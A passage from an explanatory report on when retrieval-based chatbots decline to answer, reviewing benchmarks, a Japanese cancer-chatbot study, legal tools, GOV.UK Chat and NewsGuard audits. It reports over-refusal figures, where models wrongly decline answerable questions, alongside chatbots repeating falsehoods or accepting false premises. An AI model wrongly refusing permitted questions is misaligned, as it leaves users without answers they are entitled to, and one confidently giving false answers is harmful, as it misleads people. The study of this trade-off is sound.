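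This reduced the share of misleading prompts that the models answered from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also rejected about half of the correct answers that the models had given with supportive evidence. The models' memories were too poor to be used for judging the passages. Without passages, the models answered only 12% of the 532 questions correctly. Memory is especially unreliable where rules change. If a model remembers the old £196 limit, the program would decline to answer from the current page, which lists £204, and would accept the old page.

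The contradiction check uses a separate, smaller model to test whether each passage contradicts the answer from memory, rather than comparing two answers. It allowed nearly the same share of answers to misleading prompts as the comparison did (14.0%) and rejected fewer correct answers with supportive evidence (31.0%). It fails when the answer from memory is wrong and the misleading passage supports it. For Llama on the Google questions, none of the answers to misleading prompts that passed the check were correct.

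Setiawan repeated the contradiction check for Llama on the Google questions, replacing the remembered answer with the true one, to find out how many correct answers were rejected because of bad memory. The share of correct answers rejected fell from 30.5% to 1.1% with supportive evidence, but only from 63.9% to 58.3% with degraded evidence. Setiawan suspects that the smaller model treats near misses as contradictions. Ordinary searches often return near misses, so the result with degraded evidence is more relevant to a working chatbot.

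Setiawan presents both checks as diagnostic tools and doesn't recommend using them. A simple calculation supports that position. If one question in 20 came with a misleading passage and the rest with supportive evidence, adding the conflict check to the explicit rule would prevent about 1.4 answers to misleading prompts per 100 questions, but it would also withhold about 44 answers, many of them correct.

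The study covers only small, compressed models that run on a home computer's graphics card. A program made the misleading passages, and when Setiawan audited 200 of them, he judged 13% clearly broken, such as one in which a brewery replaced the Dutch Empire. Excluding those slightly strengthened the main result. The prompts also never included a correct passage alongside the edited one. A real collection would often contain both, which might help a model spot the conflict. Larger models may be better at noticing implausible claims, but Setiawan cites earlier work that found they also tend to follow a false passage if it is coherent and convincing.

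### Missed refusals and over-refusals in larger models

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested more than 30 models, including several of the strongest of mid-2025. They took questions that leading models had answered correctly and used language models to introduce one of six defects: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, or a request for an opinion that facts can't settle. Slight changes left a question answerable, so declining it counted as an over-refusal, while more serious changes required a refusal.

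With one passage per question, OpenAI's GPT-4o declined 62.8% of the slightly altered questions, which it should have answered, and answered 4.3% of those it should have declined. (Another figure in the paper implies 11.6%.) OpenAI's o4-mini wrongly declined 17.8% and wrongly answered 21.5%. Anthropic's Claude models wrongly declined 32% to 42% and wrongly answered about 11%. Models with fewer errors of one kind generally had more of the other. When the prompt contained ten passages, Amazon's Nova Premier answered 53.7% of the questions it should have declined.

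These over-refusal rates are much higher than a builder should expect on ordinary questions, because every test question has something slightly wrong with it. The paper's most striking result is that no model exceeded 47.4% "refusal accuracy" with ten passages, but a refusal counted as accurate only if the model also gave the right reason. Even a refusal with the wrong reason protects a carer from a wrong answer. The reason matters more when the carer could fix the problem, for example by saying which benefit they mean.

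Models identified missing information far more easily than any other defect. With one passage, they declined and gave the right reason in 76% to 98% of such cases. When the passage had the wrong level of detail, such as two people's salaries for a question about a city's average income, the best model did so in only 31.1%. Part of the gap arises because models tended to give "missing information" as the reason for refusals of every kind. Still, the pattern agrees with Setiawan's finding that models recognise an absent answer much more readily than other problems with the evidence.

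Peng and colleagues measured how the wording of the prompt affects both errors. They compared a default prompt with a checklist prompt and a strict prompt on an OpenAI GPT-4 series model. The checklist prompt describes several kinds of bad question and how to respond to each, for instance by asking for clarification or pointing out a false assumption. The strict prompt tells the model to use only information from the passages and to refuse if they contain nothing relevant. The researchers used 500 answerable questions from TriviaQA, where most questions need one fact, and 500 from MuSiQue, where questions need several facts combined. They also wrote 600 unanswerable requests for each set. The share of correct answers is calculated from the published figures.

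| Questions | Prompt | Answered | Right, of all questions | Right, of those answered | Acceptable replies to unanswerable requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Default | 99.2% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 53.2% |
| TriviaQA | Checklist | 98.0% | 88.4% | 90.2% | 84.3% |
| TriviaQA | Strict | 80.0% | 74.8% | 93.5% | 83.0% |
| MuSiQue | Default | 79.6% | 49.0% | 61.6% | 61.7% |
| MuSiQue | Checklist | 59.0% | 44.0% | 74.6% | 85.8% |
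| MuSiQue | Strict | 25.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 88.0% |

Peng and colleagues describe a slight drop in performance on answerable questions when prompts are restrictive. The checklist results fit that description, but the strict prompt removed two thirds of the right answers on MuSiQue. The remaining answers were hardly more reliable than before, so the model was not declining the questions it was most likely to get wrong. This is probably because no single passage states the answer to a MuSiQue question, and a model with strict instructions may treat an answer it has to piece together as absent.

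The checklist looks like the better choice partly because the test favours it. It describes nearly the same kinds of bad request that the researchers used to write the unanswerable questions, including requests for pictures and for dangerous information. Only one of their six kinds, questions whose answer isn't in the collection, matches the carer's case. In a related experiment, GPT-4o already responded acceptably to 81% to 85% of those, compared with 17% to 45% of questions that left out an essential detail. An office could reasonably write its own checklist of the kinds of bad question its users ask, then test the prompt on new examples.

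*LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models the same instruction to answer from the passages and to say so when the passages lacked support. The questions were about invented companies and people, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. Of the 60 questions that required a refusal, 54 were answerable questions with the supporting passages removed. The same 54 questions, with the passages in place, measured over-refusal. The researchers wrote the test in Japanese and translated it into English. Eight of the models show the range of results.

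| Model | Declined when it should (Japanese) | Declined when it should (English) | Over-refusal (Japanese) | Over-refusal (English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0% | 96.7% | 14.8% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5 | 90.0% | 93.3% | 3.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.0% | 93.3% | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 88.3% | 0% | 9.3% |
| o3 | 81.7% | 83.3% | 1.9% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 86.7% | 90.0% | 5.6% | 11.1% |
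| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 90.0% | 91.7% | 13.0% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 83.3% | 20.4% | 22.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 declined most reliably, but it also wrongly declined many questions. In English, it correctly declined 58 of 60 questions, against 56 for GPT-5, and wrongly declined 20 of 54, against 5 for GPT-5. Llama 3.1 8B did worse than GPT-5 on both measures in both languages, so a better model can reduce both kinds of error. In a test this small, differences of two or three questions could easily be chance.

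Llama's result also depends heavily on the test. In Itai and colleagues' test, it answered 17% of the English questions it should have declined and 40% of the Japanese ones. Under Setiawan's explicit rule, a compressed version of the same model answered no more than 1% of questions with missing evidence. Itai and colleagues wrote irrelevant passages to share keywords with the question, and they didn't give their models a fixed format that began with a choice to answer or abstain. Either difference could explain much of the gap.

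No wording has a fixed effect across systems. In do Rosario and colleagues' test, even finished products from OpenAI and Google behaved differently under the same instruction. The newest model in the other three comparisons is GPT-5, released in August 2025, so an office using a current model needs to measure both errors itself.

### Does reasoning help models to decline?

Setiawan's step-by-step prompt seems to help slightly, since it lowered the rate of answering misleading prompts from 41.6% to 37.8%. All of that drop came from Phi. Llama and Qwen hardly changed on the Google questions, and Llama answered slightly more of the misleading HotpotQA questions. Phi also declined more often in general. With supportive evidence, it declined 16% of the Google questions it had answered correctly under the explicit rule.

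However, the reply format makes this a poor test of reasoning. The model had to write its decision first, then the answer and a confidence score, and only then its reasoning. It therefore had to choose before writing out any steps, which removes the main advantage of asking for a judgement first. A builder who uses a structured format should put the assessment before the decision.

Models with built-in reasoning are a fairer test of whether reasoning helps, and the effect is still small. When Muhamed and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4 use up to 4,096 reasoning tokens before replying, its refusal accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. In Itai and colleagues' test, the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B correctly declined two more questions than the standard version in Japanese and one more in English, but it also wrongly declined four more in Japanese.

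*AbstentionBench* (2025), subtitled "Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions", reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It combines 20 datasets covering six kinds of situation in which a model should decline. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites it among the evidence that neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably solves the problem. The retrieval tests here support the milder claim that reasoning makes little difference, but they don't show that it makes refusals worse.

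Training seems to matter more. In the OLMo 2 family of open models, Muhamed and colleagues found that versions trained on people's or models' preferences between replies had higher refusal accuracy at every size than versions trained only on example replies. At 7 billion parameters, their accuracy was 3.4 times as high. But the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, reached only 19.3%.

### How a model comes to answer anyway

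Nguyen and colleagues looked inside ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to see how they choose between answering and declining. They used questions that have no definite answer, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and questions with a supporting document removed, along with answerable ones for comparison. Just before the model writes its first token, they calculated

margin = highest score of any token that begins an answer − highest score of any token that begins a refusal

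The model leans towards answering if the margin is zero or more, and towards declining if it is negative. In the earlier invented example, where "You" had a probability of 40% and "Unfortunately" 25%, the margin is ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25), or 0.47, which favours answering. The sign of the margin correctly predicted whether the models answered or declined in 97.6% of cases.

The margin was higher for an answerable question than for an unanswerable one about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal signals therefore reflect whether a question can be answered, but the margin still favoured answering for 11% to 41% of unanswerable questions, depending on the model.

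To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues broke the margin into contributions from the model's parts. A language model consists of a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which processes the information at each token. Their outputs add up, so

margin = κ + v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K

where v₁ to v_K are the contributions of the K parts and κ is a small remainder. A positive contribution favours answering and a negative one favours declining.

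The researchers then attached an adjustable gate to each part and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They repeated the training with pressure to open every gate, then with pressure to close every gate. Most gates opened or closed according to the pressure. The few that didn't belonged to parts that matter for the decision. Nguyen and colleagues call these parts, typically about 5% of the total, the commit-abstain circuit.

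Parts of the model that promote answering tend to be in earlier layers, and parts that promote declining tend to be in later ones. The earlier parts have often built up too large a margin for the later ones to reverse. In Qwen 3.5 4B, the margin on one unanswerable question still favoured answering by 3.25 after the last layer.

Changing the strength of these parts produced the same trade-off as changing the prompt. When the researchers moderately amplified the parts that promote declining, the share of unanswerable questions the models answered fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the share of answerable questions they declined rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying the parts that promote answering had the reverse effect. At extreme strengths, the parts that promote answering almost eliminated over-refusals, but those that promote declining never eliminated unsupported answers.

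The two labels simplify what these parts do. Switching off the parts that supposedly promote answering made the models answer more often, not less, and made the margin much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. Those parts evidently also carry information about whether a question is answerable. Adding all the contributions into one number loses some of that information, since a small classifier trained on the separate contributions made better decisions than the margin alone.

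These findings help explain why a refusal rule can fail even when the model has detected a gap, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't compare prompts with and without such a rule. They tested only unanswerable questions. Misleading passages may be harder, because they contain an apparent answer and may produce little internal signal to decline.

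## What does refusing cost when the sources are thin?

When the documents don't contain an answer, refusing to give one can prevent more errors than retrieval does. The downside depends on how many answerable questions the chatbot also refuses and where its users turn next. A Japanese study of chatbots for cancer information is a useful test of this tradeoff because the official source covered only half of the study's questions.

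### Six chatbots for cancer information

Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, made six chatbots by combining two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, with three sources of information. Two chatbots searched the Cancer Information Service, the Japanese National Cancer Center's website of reviewed medical information. Two used Google search results, and two had no retrieval and answered from what the models had learned in training.

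The researchers prepared 62 questions in Japanese that members of the public might ask. The official website covers 31 of them. The other 31 reflect common concerns on Yahoo! Answers, and the researchers confirmed that the official website had nothing on them. They prompted the model to use the context and, if it didn't know the answer, to say so rather than make one up. The chatbots without retrieval apparently received the same instruction, but they answered every question.

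In this study, an answer counted as a hallucination if it contained invented names, incorrect information or medical claims that lacked evidence. Cautiously worded answers also counted if they could cause harm, such as a chatbot's reply that eating a lot of sugar might make cancer grow. An answer that accurately repeated a bad web page was therefore counted as a hallucination.

The published percentages divide hallucinations by all the questions asked. The table divides them by the questions answered.

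| Source and model | Covered questions answered (of 31) | Wrong among those | Other questions answered (of 31) | Wrong among those | Error rate among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official website, GPT-4 | 22 | 0 | 0 | – | 0% |
| Official website, GPT-3.5 | 30 | 2 (7%) | 0 | – | 7% |
| Google, GPT-4 | 14 | 2 (14%) | 16 | 6 (38%) | 27% |
| Google, GPT-3.5 | 28 | 3 (11%) | 22 | 11 (50%) | 28% |
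| No retrieval, GPT-4 | 31 | 12 (39%) | 31 | 11 (35%) | 37% |
| No retrieval, GPT-3.5 | 31 | 15 (48%) | 31 | 10 (32%) | 40% |

Web search made the answers to the covered questions much more reliable. GPT-3.5 made three errors in 28 answers with Google and 15 in 31 without it.

On the other questions, web search didn't improve the answers. GPT-4 made six errors with Google instead of 11, but only because it answered 16 questions instead of 31. At its error rate without retrieval, it would have made about six errors in 16 answers. GPT-3.5 declined nine of these questions and still made 11 errors, one more than without retrieval. The two chatbots on the official website made no errors because they declined all 31 questions.

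Nishisako and colleagues suspect that the web pages themselves contained misinformation or unsupported claims, although they didn't check the pages. When they asked which mushroom works best against cancer, both Google-based chatbots named the turkey tail mushroom, a claim the researchers classed as lacking evidence. A refusal rule gives little protection when the source itself is wrong, as with the benefits office's outdated page.

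The study reports that the odds of a hallucination were 9.4 times as high with Google as with the official website. Much of that gap arises because the official-website chatbots declined every question their source didn't cover. On the covered questions alone, the Google-based chatbots made five errors in 42 answers and the official-website chatbots made two in 52. That is an odds ratio of about 3.4, and with so few errors the difference could easily be due to chance.

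The GPT-4 chatbot's perfect score is also uncertain. By the calculation behind the rule of three, no errors in 22 answers is compatible with a true error rate of up to 13%, and declining all 31 unanswerable questions is compatible with answering as many as 9% of them. One author classified the replies and consulted a physician about the ambiguous ones, so the error counts depend heavily on one person's judgement. The researchers collected the replies between May and September 2024, and newer models may answer more accurately from the same pages.

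The study doesn't isolate the effect of temperature, retrieval depth or the refusal rule. The researchers don't report the temperature or how many passages the chatbots retrieved from the official website. For the Google-based chatbots, they say only that the search results included the ten top-ranked sites. Every chatbot was instructed to admit ignorance, so the results don't show that this instruction alone caused the refusals.

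A perfect error rate also doesn't settle which chatbot is best. On the official website, GPT-3.5 gave 28 answers without hallucinations and two with them, while GPT-4 gave 22 without and none with. If each answer without hallucinations earns one point, GPT-4 scores higher only when the penalty for each hallucinated answer is more than three points. Most people would probably set a higher penalty than that for cancer information, but for questions about a library's opening hours, the model that answers more questions would be the better choice.

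### Silent sources and hidden answers

The GPT-4 chatbot on the official website declined 40 of the 62 questions. It was right to decline 31 of them, because the website had no answer. The website did contain answers to the other nine, which makes an over-refusal rate of 29%. The chatbot's coverage, the share of questions it answered, was 35%, but this figure doesn't distinguish correct refusals from incorrect ones.

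When a chatbot refuses because its sources don't cover the question, it needs more documents. If carers keep asking about holidays abroad, the benefits office should publish the four-week rule. Some questions, including the one about mushrooms, have no good answer to publish. For these, Nishisako and colleagues propose standard replies that explain the lack of evidence or give a warning.

When a chatbot refuses a question that its database covers, the fix is different and usually involves the search. Nishisako and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's nine over-refusals came from faulty retrieval or from the way they had structured the database. But their counts suggest that GPT-4 itself was partly responsible. GPT-3.5, which appears to have searched the same database, declined only one covered question, so it must have answered at least eight of the nine that GPT-4 declined. It made only two errors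 on covered questions, so at least six of those answers were free of hallucinations. Some of them may have come from memory or been vague, but the search probably found useful pages for several of the questions that GPT-4 declined.

In the Korean study of policy reports, Khoeurn and colleagues asked their plain chatbot to compare commuting times in several places, and the search found both passages with the figures. In all three runs, the chatbot replied that it could not confirm the answer from the retrieved material. The multi-agent system reported times of about 56 and 57 minutes in two counties and 41 to 49 minutes in the cities. A larger collection or a better search would not have helped the plain chatbot.

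An office can find out why its chatbot declines questions by taking a random sample of them from the log and having a member of staff look for each answer in the collection. If the answer isn't there, the office may need a new page. If it is there, the staff member checks whether the passage reached the prompt. If it didn't, the likely cause is the search. Otherwise, it is the instruction or the model. Loosening the refusal rule before fixing the search would make the chatbot answer from poor passages.

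Chatbots sometimes fail to answer because of technical faults, not because they refuse. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) reports that in a July 2025 test of legal research tools, such faults kept Counsel Stack from responding to four of about 200 questions and Midpage to three. Counting these failures as refusals would make a product look more cautious than it is.

### A narrow source doesn't make the answers reliable

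The results are less encouraging for legal tools, though lawyers also ask harder questions than most cancer patients. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 questions to three commercial products that search legal documents. They classed a response as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. They classed refusals, answers that missed the question and answers without proper citations as "incomplete". The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

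| Product | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 62% | about 17% | about 45% |

Ask Practical Law AI draws only on articles by its publisher's lawyers, and Magesh and colleagues attribute its many incomplete responses to this small collection. It hallucinated on the same share of all questions as Lexis+ AI, but among the questions each tool answered, its hallucination rate was about twice as high.

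GPT-4 on the cancer website and Ask Practical Law AI both had a small, professionally written source. GPT-4 declined every question outside its source and made no errors in the rest. Ask Practical Law AI declined to answer far more often than its competitors, but its remaining answers were still poor. In a trial question outside the main test, the user wrongly assumed that Justice Ginsburg had not joined the US Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage. The product accepted this and added more false information about the case.

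A high refusal rate is weak evidence of the quality of the answers a chatbot does give. Answer length also affects the comparison between tools. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Ask Practical Law AI's averaged 175, so each Westlaw answer had more chances to contain an error.

These products date from the spring of 2024. The Vals AI test took place a year later and included ChatGPT and three specialist products that Magesh and colleagues had not tested. Accuracy scores were between 78% and 81%. Refusal was evidently rare by then, at least on these questions. Only eight responses from ChatGPT, eight from Midpage and two from Alexi reported missing sources.

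The two tests aren't comparable enough to show how much legal tools improved. Vals AI told each product which jurisdiction to search, which made retrieval easier, and its accuracy score allowed partial credit. Companies could also withdraw their products before publication, and Vals AI has a customer relationship with at least one participant.

### How often does a government chatbot answer?

For a benefits office, the closest comparison is GOV.UK Chat. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots with more than 10,000 users and about 26,000 questions. The latest figures are 90% accuracy and an 88% answer rate on questions within the chatbot's scope.

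If the 90% applies to the answers given to those questions, then of every 100 in-scope questions, about 79 get an accurate answer, nine get an inaccurate one and 12 get none. More questions would then go unanswered than get an inaccurate answer. Not all nine inaccurate answers are confabulations, because the assessors often marked an answer as inaccurate when it covered only part of the question.

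This answer rate is higher than laboratory tests might suggest. DSIT says the 2025 app test used Claude Sonnet 4. In Itai and colleagues' test, the same model wrongly declined 37% of the answerable English questions. The two tests used different questions, prompts and definitions of an answer, so an office shouldn't expect either figure to hold for its own chatbot.

During the web pilot, the team noticed that some users got no answer because of how they phrased their questions. It then let the chatbot ask a clarifying question when the original was ambiguous. A carer who asks the office's chatbot "How long can I go away for?" could mean a holiday abroad or a break from caring at home. Asking which one takes the user a few seconds, while declining leaves them without an answer and guessing risks a wrong one. Clarification can't help when the question is already clear but the sources don't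 contain the rule.

An outside test found less accurate answers on tax. In May 2026, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British group that helps people on low incomes with tax, asked the chatbot a series of common questions. LITRG reports in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) that the chatbot told a user who gave a house to their sister that no capital gains tax would arise. The tax rules generally treat such a gift as a disposal at market value, so tax may be due. LITRG doesn't publish counts, and it acknowledges that its sample was much smaller than the government's and covered only tax. Even so, a refusal with a link would have served this user better than the answer did.

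### What happened when news chatbots stopped declining?

NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods and rates news sites, regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims in the news. A chatbot can debunk the claim, repeat it or give no response. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025. The debunking and error rates in the table are calculated from its figures.

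| Measure | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no response | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Error rate among answers | 26% | 35% |
| False claims and non-responses together | 49% | 35% |

False claims nearly doubled as a share of all responses. But the combined failure rate, which NewsGuard also publishes, fell by 14 percentage points over the same year, because it counts declining to answer as the same failure as repeating a falsehood. Neither figure alone shows whether users were better off. The chatbots debunked 14 more claims in every 100 and repeated 17 more, so the change was an improvement only if the harm of a false answer is less than about 0.8 times the benefit of a correct one, which few people would accept for political falsehoods.

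The old refusals had also tended to fall on questions the chatbots were more likely to get wrong. If nothing else had changed, 31 declined questions would have become 14 right answers and 17 wrong ones, an error rate of 55%, compared with 26% for the answers the chatbots were already giving.

NewsGuard blames the change on web search, which let the chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposed them to propaganda sites. Search plausibly contributed, but it can't easily explain the whole change, because it made most models only slightly less likely to decline in the controlled comparison by Xie and colleagues. Developers may also have trained their chatbots to answer more often.

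Two months are a weak basis for a trend, because each audit uses only a small number of claims, some of which are harder than others. The combined rate of false claims and non-responses was 40% in June 2025, according to NewsGuard (2025). It fell to 25% in July, when NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) recorded 20% false claims and 5% non-responses, then rose to 35% in August. In January 2026, the share of false claims alone was more than 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026).

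A joint test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard from July 2026 had a better result. They put 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six chatbots with web access, which debunked the falsehoods about three quarters of the time on average (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The political scientist Morgan Wack, whom NPR interviewed, has found in separate research that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. The cancer study is consistent with this finding.

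### Where do users go after a refusal?

A refusal prevents harm only if the user doesn't get the same wrong answer somewhere else. A patient who gets no answer from the official cancer chatbot may well search the web. The Google-based chatbots give a rough idea of that risk. When they used web results to answer questions the official website didn't cover, 38% to 50% of their answers were wrong.

Penalty scoring can account for what users do after a refusal. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, whether it comes from the chatbot or another source. If half of the users who receive a refusal turn to a source that is wrong 38% of the time, each refusal loses 0.45 points on average, and the confidence the chatbot needs before answering falls from 80% to about 71%. If the refusal instead gives a helpline number, 80% of users call it, and staff answer correctly 95% of the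 time, each refusal gains 0.6 points, before any deduction for waiting, and the threshold rises to 92%.

The quality of the referral should therefore affect how often a chatbot declines to answer. An office with a good helpline can use a strict refusal rule, but one that leaves users to search for themselves should be more willing to let its chatbot answer. A carer who loses a benefit because of an error on another website is still harmed, even if the office isn't responsible for that error.

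Of the 116 refusals in the cancer study, only 18 gave the user any further information. Someone in Sapporo, for example, asked which hospital to choose for a friend with bile duct cancer. Two chatbots replied only that the text contained no such information. GPT-3.5 using the official website also lacked the answer, but it suggested contacting a cancer support centre that could help find a suitable hospital. The chatbots without retrieval listed hospitals, including one that doesn't exist.

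Web search can be a worse alternative to a chatbot than it seems. In the NPR test, chatbots left falsehoods unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. A search failed if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false claim. The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links. NPR also cites research from Washington University in St. Louis that found the cited sources didn't support about one in nine claims in Google's summaries. After NPR told Microsoft which questions its Bing summaries had got wrong, Bing began showing only the links for those questions.

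Referring users to people has drawbacks too. GOV.UK Chat is meant partly to reduce calls to government helplines, which receive more than 100,000 a day according to LITRG. Some participants in the pilots told the Government Digital Service that the chatbot had saved them a call. Others wanted an adviser who could see their personal information, and the team plans eventually to hand users over to departmental staff within the same conversation. This should lose fewer people than giving them a telephone number, because they won't have to start again.

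The pilot surveys provide little evidence of how users react to refusals. In the app pilot, 73% of respondents found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. These percentages appear to come from only 45 responses, so the true share who found it useful could plausibly be between 59% and 84%. The published results also don't separate users who got an answer from those who didn't. An office could learn more by checking whether people who get a refusal rephrase the question, follow the link, call the helpline or leave.

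### Partial answers and hedges

A chatbot can also share the information it has and say what is missing, as the Government Digital Service designed GOV.UK Chat to do. In the benefits office, the chatbot could reply to the carer's holiday question in several ways while the four-week rule is still missing.

| Kind of reply | Invented example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I can't find an answer in our guidance." | The carer searches elsewhere or gives up |
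| Referral | "Our guidance doesn't cover this. Please call us before you book." | The carer has to wait, or doesn't call |
| Partial answer | "Our guidance doesn't give a limit for Carer's Allowance. You must tell us about trips of more than four weeks." | The carer assumes that any shorter trip is allowed |
| Late hedge | "You can go abroad for up to 13 weeks." A note three paragraphs later adds that this rule may not cover Carer's Allowance. | The carer reads only the first line |

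The late hedge is the worst of these. When LITRG asked GOV.UK Chat whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to give back their winter fuel payment, the chatbot began with a confident "No". That is right only if the person's total taxable income stays below the £35,000 threshold, and other income could take them over it. The reply then suggested checking the threshold and linked to the correct guidance, but LITRG warns that a user may stop reading after the first line.

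In the NPR test, Meta AI's warning came even later in its reply. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, the chatbot attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it; the claim came from a fake video. The reply didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that there was no official confirmation. NPR didn't count such replies as successful debunks. It first checked whether a reply began with an accurate answer or directly challenged the false premise, which is a sensible test for an office to copy.

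Users of an official chatbot may be especially likely to miss a hedge. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2024) reports that some people using GOV.UK Chat underestimated or dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. An opening sentence that states which fact is missing probably helps these users more than a general warning that the chatbot can make mistakes.

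A hedged answer can also include information from outside the sources. When ChatGPT couldn't find a judgment or law in the Vals AI test, it often said so and then answered from its training data, which sometimes earned partial credit. A lawyer can use such an answer as a lead and look up the law, but a carer has no easy way to check it.

The safest partial answer opens with what the guidance doesn't cover, adds a related fact only if the user is unlikely to mistake it for the answer, and ends with someone to ask. The partial reply in the table doesn't meet that standard, because users could easily mistake the duty to report trips of more than four weeks for permission to take shorter ones. The office should either add that the duty doesn't set a limit or leave the duty out.

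## Can a separate check decide better than a rule in the prompt?

A separate check can do better than a refusal rule if it is good at telling right answers from wrong ones, because most of the answers it withholds will then be wrong. A check that can't tell them apart only makes the chatbot decline more often. In experiments, combining a judgement of the retrieved passages with the model's confidence has clearly improved results, as have some kinds of training. Adding a check to a prompt that already contains a good instruction has so far achieved very little.

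### How selective generation works

With a refusal rule, the model that writes the answer also decides whether to refuse. Joren and colleagues moved that decision to a separate program, a method they call selective generation.

A second language model reads the question and the retrieved passages and labels the context sufficient or insufficient.

The program also estimates how confident the answering model is. For open models, Joren and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question and asked the model five times whether its answer was right. That would be expensive with a commercial model, so they asked commercial models for the two most likely answers with a probability for each, and kept the more likely one. Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between sampled answers, could also be used to estimate confidence.

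A logistic regression, a simple statistical model that turns a weighted sum into a probability, then combines the two signals:

P(answer is right) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a + b × confidence + c × sufficiency)))

Sufficiency is 1 if the label is "sufficient" and 0 otherwise. The program fits the weights a, b and c to questions with known answers. If the weights are −3, 4 and 1.5, an answer with 80% confidence scores 0.85 when its passages are labelled "sufficient" and 0.55 when they aren't.

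Finally, the builder chooses a threshold, and the chatbot declines whenever the score falls below it. With these weights and a threshold of 0.6, the chatbot must be at least 48% confident to answer when the passages are sufficient, and at least 85% confident when they are not.

### How accurate is the label?

To test the labelling, experts marked 115 questions and their passages by hand. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), two of the researchers, report in their summary, *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the experts at least 93% of the time. With so few examples, the true figure could plausibly be between 87% and 96%. For selective generation, the researchers used FLAMe, a Google model that was slightly less accurate but cheaper to run.

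They gave FLAMe the passages in chunks of 1,600 tokens and counted the context as sufficient if any one chunk was. This works for the carer's holiday question, which a single line can answer. It can fail when the answer needs facts from two chunks or when one chunk contradicts another.

Other labellers make more mistakes. *S2G-RAG* (2026) describes a system that keeps searching until a judge model finds the evidence sufficient. The judge rarely stopped the search too early, with a false-positive rate of 6.4%, but it called 31.6% of sufficient contexts insufficient. Calling a sufficient context insufficient only leads to another search in that system. A chatbot that declined whenever this judge found the evidence insufficient would leave nearly a third of the questions with sufficient passages unanswered.

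### Why not decline whenever the passages fall short?

Models often answer wrongly when the passages are insufficient. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, an open Google model, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions when it had no passages and 66.1% when it had insufficient ones. The second figure covers only the questions with insufficient passages. Those questions may be harder than the rest, so the passages may not explain the whole rise.

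The simplest remedy is to decline to answer whenever the label is "insufficient". The 115 hand-marked examples, 52 of which had insufficient passages, show what this would do with a perfect labeller. The table gives each model's replies to those 52 and its error rate among answers on all 115 before and after the remedy, calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Error rate now | Error rate if it declined all 52 |
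|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 8 | 32 | 20% | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 19 | 28 | 26% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 21 | 26 | 34% | 15% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 5 | 18 | 29 | 40% | 26% |

For three of the models, the remedy would discard five right answers and about 20 wrong ones, a trade most offices would gladly accept. For GPT-4o, it would discard more right answers than wrong ones, so it would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The loss of right answers would be heavier on HotpotQA, where the models correctly answered 38% to 60% of the questions with insufficient context.

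A model can answer correctly without sufficient passages because it learned the answer in training, guessed a yes-or-no question, or found the one fact it was missing in the passages. Joren and colleagues count all such answers as correct, so they combine the label for whether the passages are sufficient with the model's confidence rather than using the label alone. A benefits office would class most of these answers as confabulations and would lose little by discarding them. It would mainly lose useful answers when the labeller wrongly rejected good passages.

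These models date from 2024, and some later ones, such as GPT-5 in Itai and colleagues' test, leave less for a check to catch.

### Moving the threshold over ten answers

Suppose a check has scored ten answers. The six right ones score 0.96, 0.93, 0.90, 0.81, 0.74 and 0.58, and the four wrong ones score 0.86, 0.66, 0.41 and 0.30. The last two columns of the table give the total points when a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses either 1 or 4.

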